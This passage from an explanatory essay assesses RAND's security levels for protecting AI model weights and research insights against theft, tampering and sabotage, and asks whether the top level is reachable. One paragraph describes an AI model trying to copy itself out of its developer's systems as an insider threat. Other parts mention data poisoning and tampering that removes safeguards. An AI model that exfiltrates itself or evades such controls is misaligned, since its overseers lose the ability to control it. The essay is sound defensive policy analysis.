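| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff, protection for whistleblowers |
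| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Soundproofed and shielded rooms, strict travel policies, no AI coding assistants that run outside the company |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on insights, government-style vetting, living quarters on site |

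The ranking of attackers is less informative for insights than for weights. The experts rated human intelligence operations highly feasible for every tier, whereas in 2024 RAND had scored bribery as likely infeasible for OC1 and OC2. They also judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that rely on former employees, because these attacks exploit the defender's mistakes. If an amateur can learn a secret from a careless researcher, a more capable attacker adds little to that risk. Yet exit procedures for departing staff first appear at ISL2, higher than the experts' ratings would suggest.

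A thief's resources matter more after the theft. A thief can run stolen weights straight away, but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. A thief who has these can apply the method to every later model, so it may be worth more to a rival developer than any single set of weights. A thief without them could still sell the method.

RAND's levels still don't cover tampering, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered it only where it helps someone steal insights. SecurityWeek, which discussed RAND's 2024 report with two of its authors, warned that altered weights can make a model's output useless or dangerous. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added unauthorised modification to the risks its security should prevent, partly because an attacker could use it to remove a model's safeguards. But Google still states the required protection in levels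 based on RAND's.

RAND's levels can mislead when the danger is tampering, because a company well protected against theft by a state could still be poorly protected against sabotage by the same state. Some SL3 measures would help against tampering, such as two-person approval and frequent comparison of systems with a trusted configuration. Limits on outgoing data, which become mandatory at SL4, would help much less, because an attacker can alter a model without copying it out of the company's systems.

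Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more attractive as competitors catch up. A country with equally good models gains little by stealing a rival's, but could gain a lot by secretly slowing the rival down just as AI begins to automate AI research. Thiergart thought that even a short setback at that point might have permanent effects. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force's 2026 draft, therefore covers theft, tampering and disruption together.

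A model that tries to copy itself out of the company also fits RAND's scale poorly because it has an employee's access and perhaps a professional's hacking skill, but no budget. Thiergart and colleagues call such a model a distinct form of insider threat. They think defences against states overlap substantially with defences against it, but their first draft has no measures specific to it. A company that applies a RAND level to this risk relies on that overlap.

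### AI tools and the 2024 scores

AI systems have become much better at hacking since RAND published its feasibility scores in 2024. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI could help with several stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long attack on its own, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

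Newer models made that finding out of date within months. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* concluded that leading AI agents can now perform complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. IFP, the policy institute that published Nevo's proposal for SL5, called the two models a significant jump in the ability to carry out large-scale attacks autonomously. OpenAI's later model, Astra, is even more capable.

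It is less clear which attackers gain most from AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* says that less sophisticated criminal groups, as well as states, could use AI agents for large-scale attacks. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. But the best-documented case involves a strong attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security. Tests show what the models can do for anyone who gets past their safeguards, but not how many amateurs have done so.

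RAND's attacker tiers are ambiguous when AI makes an attacker more capable. RAND defines OC1 by a hobbyist's budget and skill, but it also describes each tier as operations "comparable to" those of a given number of people. If a hobbyist with $1,000 could rent AI agents that do the work of ten experienced hackers, he would still be in OC1 by budget but in OC3 by ability. Under the first reading, RAND would have to raise OC1's scores, and a company would add measures to SL1. Under the second, the scores could stay the same, and the company would leave SL1 alone and aim for a higher level.

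The choice affects some kinds of attack much more than others. Of the 14 vectors that first matter at SL3, five are ordinary digital intrusion. If AI tools made all five feasible for OC2, RAND's rule would move the defences against them down to SL2, which would then cover ten new vectors instead of five. AI would help less with the eight that depend on physical access, human contacts, supply chains or hard-to-reach networks, because an AI agent can write a persuasive message to an employee but can't carry a device into a data centre. The remaining vector is specific to AI and could belong to either group.

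AI makes a single ranking of attackers harder to defend. Digital skill used to be a fair guide to an attacker's other resources, since people who could find unknown software flaws usually had money and colleagues. If AI makes that skill easy to acquire while access and legal cover stay scarce, an attacker could have the digital skill of OC3 but otherwise only match OC1. Google's argument that poorly resourced weapon makers are unlikely to be OC3 thieves depends on skill and resources still going together.

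Cheaper attacks also let attackers make more attempts, which a score for a single operation doesn't account for. If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, going from five attempts to fifty raises the chance of at least one success from about 23 percent to about 92 percent.

Defenders have the same tools and may find their own flaws first, so higher scores for attackers don't necessarily mean more thefts. The scores are also hard to correct from experience. Successful state operations often stay secret, and no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

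RAND reprinted its attacker tiers unchanged in July 2026, including the 2024 budgets. Its experts had rated attacks on insights at a workshop 14 months earlier, before Mythos and GPT-5.5 existed. Grading security by attacker still makes sense with the new models, but experts need to review both the scores and the lists of measures again. RAND should also revise the tiers to say whether an attacker's rented AI agents count as staff, since staff numbers and budgets no longer determine how capable an operation is.

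### Whether anyone can reach SL5

Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The main reason for pessimism is that a developer can't simply lock its weights away, because researchers have to run the model, technicians have to repair the machines and engineers have to install new code. Each of these tasks gives a patient attacker another opportunity. Sceptics also doubt that any company would accept the isolation and supplier restrictions that SL5 requires. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent, and would rather see more work on limiting the damage after a theft.

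This dispute is partly about what counts as success. RAND expects SL5 to stop only "most" top-priority operations, and gives no percentage or time period. If SL5 stops each operation with 80 percent probability and three states each try once, the chance that all three fail is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 percent. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both be right, because SL5 would be working as defined, but a fourth attempt would make theft of the weights more likely than not.

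RAND considered SL5 not yet possible in 2024, but has since become more optimistic about securing facilities that run already trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, proposes a design for such facilities at SL5 and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them now. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, control what passes between the parts, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check that critical components do only what they should.

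This partly answers Thiergart's question from May 2025 about whether customers or staff could use a model at SL5 at all. They could, but with limited connections, software that doesn't change and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim that the facilities are feasible has not yet been tested against a real attacker.

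SL5 poses a different problem for the developers that most need it. A company close to automating AI research gets more and more of a model's value from using it internally, and it constantly trains new models and rewrites its software. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, it would have to test and sign all code before running it on systems with direct access to the weights. Experiments designed by AI models would run outside those systems, in a confined part of the isolated network.

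New training data is harder to control than code. The draft would require developers to hold all outside data in an isolated area until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it, because an attacker could hide harmful material in it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that the problem needs research breakthroughs. RAND could leave this problem out because its SL5 covers only theft. Adding protection against tampering, as critics of RAND's narrow scope want, therefore makes the top level harder to reach.

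Hardware is another obstacle. Some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's main processor, so the chip can't protect a model entirely by itself. Manufacturers also don't design commercial chips to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, and an AI developer that asks for them after a chip's design is finished has to wait for the next generation.

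Staffing may be the hardest part of meeting the standard. Thiergart argued that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, that many essential engineers are not US citizens, and that few of the best would move to a remote data centre. Thiergart also thought that the extreme division of information common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, but this division is RAND's main way of protecting insights. RAND and Thiergart therefore disagree about whether AI researchers could work under it, although both want protection against leading states.

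The experts in RAND's 2026 study disagreed similarly. Those from intelligence mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the measures were necessary or worth the money. On the strictest measures in general, both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive.

Waiting is likely to make SL5 more expensive. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A company that builds a data centre without shielding in 2026 is therefore likely to find SL5 harder to reach there in 2029.

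SL5 looks achievable for a fixed model that a few people use in a special building, but nobody has shown that a company could reach it while training and studying new models at a competitive speed. Pessimism about SL5 is still a poor reason to neglect the lower levels, because a system that forces a state to spend a year and $10 million on a theft will keep out most other thieves. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a company's security level matters even if the company can't withstand the top operations, though it also warns that protection against states would slow safety research a lot.

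### Whether the labels mean anything

A common complaint in cybersecurity is that formal levels reward an organisation for following its policy, even if the policy is wrong. Suppose Kestrel's developer requires two people to approve every change to sensitive code, but the second person always clicks "approve" without looking. An auditor who checks the records will find no violations. Even perfect compliance wouldn't help against an attack the policy doesn't cover.

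RAND's levels are less open to this complaint than a plain checklist, because they include tests that try to defeat the system, such as practice thefts of the weights at SL4. A company that meets every other item but loses its weights to the red team has not reached the level. The complaint applies more strongly when a company uses the label without the tests. Stelling and colleagues called Google's wording, "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", a vague qualifier, although they praised Google for giving reasons for each level.

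Some writers also apply the labels to companies that never claimed them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes security at frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. Anthropic's own reports exclude sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop, and the last level Google is known to have claimed is SL2. The same essay discusses the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, which reportedly began on the day Anthropic launched the restricted model. Nobody stole the weights, so even a correct weight security level would not have helped anyone foresee the incident.

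The names can also cause confusion. ISA/IEC 62443, the older standard for industrial equipment, also calls its levels SL1 to SL4, so security engineers at a factory and at an AI developer may mean different things by "SL3". RAND's change to WSL and ISL helps, but Google and Anthropic had both used the older terms in their frameworks, so readers now have to know that RAND's SL4 and WSL4 are the same level.

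RAND's study of other dangerous industries found that a working regime needs requirements, leadership, verification and enforcement. The security levels can supply only the requirements. Critics who call the levels empty labels are therefore mostly describing a lack of the other three, which better names or a different scale would not supply either.

Developers have made almost the opposite complaint, that requirements are too specific. Companies objected to the EU's draft Code on these grounds, and Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. These objections have some force against individual figures, such as a cap of 20 people, that may suit one company and not another. They are weaker against specifying which attackers a company should defend against, since it can change all its controls and still intend to stop the same attackers.

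Advocates of open models mostly question whether developers should guard weights at all, so they have had little reason to argue about the details of RAND's scale. Their case is strongest when a downloadable model is as capable as the guarded one, and Google's framework allows weaker security in roughly that situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that closed models were still more capable on average, so their weights are still worth stealing. RAND did not oppose open release and said the decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

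RAND's levels grade protection against the theft of model weights, so they are of no use to a developer that publishes its weights. That developer's users still need to know that the file they download is the one the developer made, and that nobody tampered with the model during training. A scale that also graded protection against tampering would be useful to developers whether or not they publish their weights.
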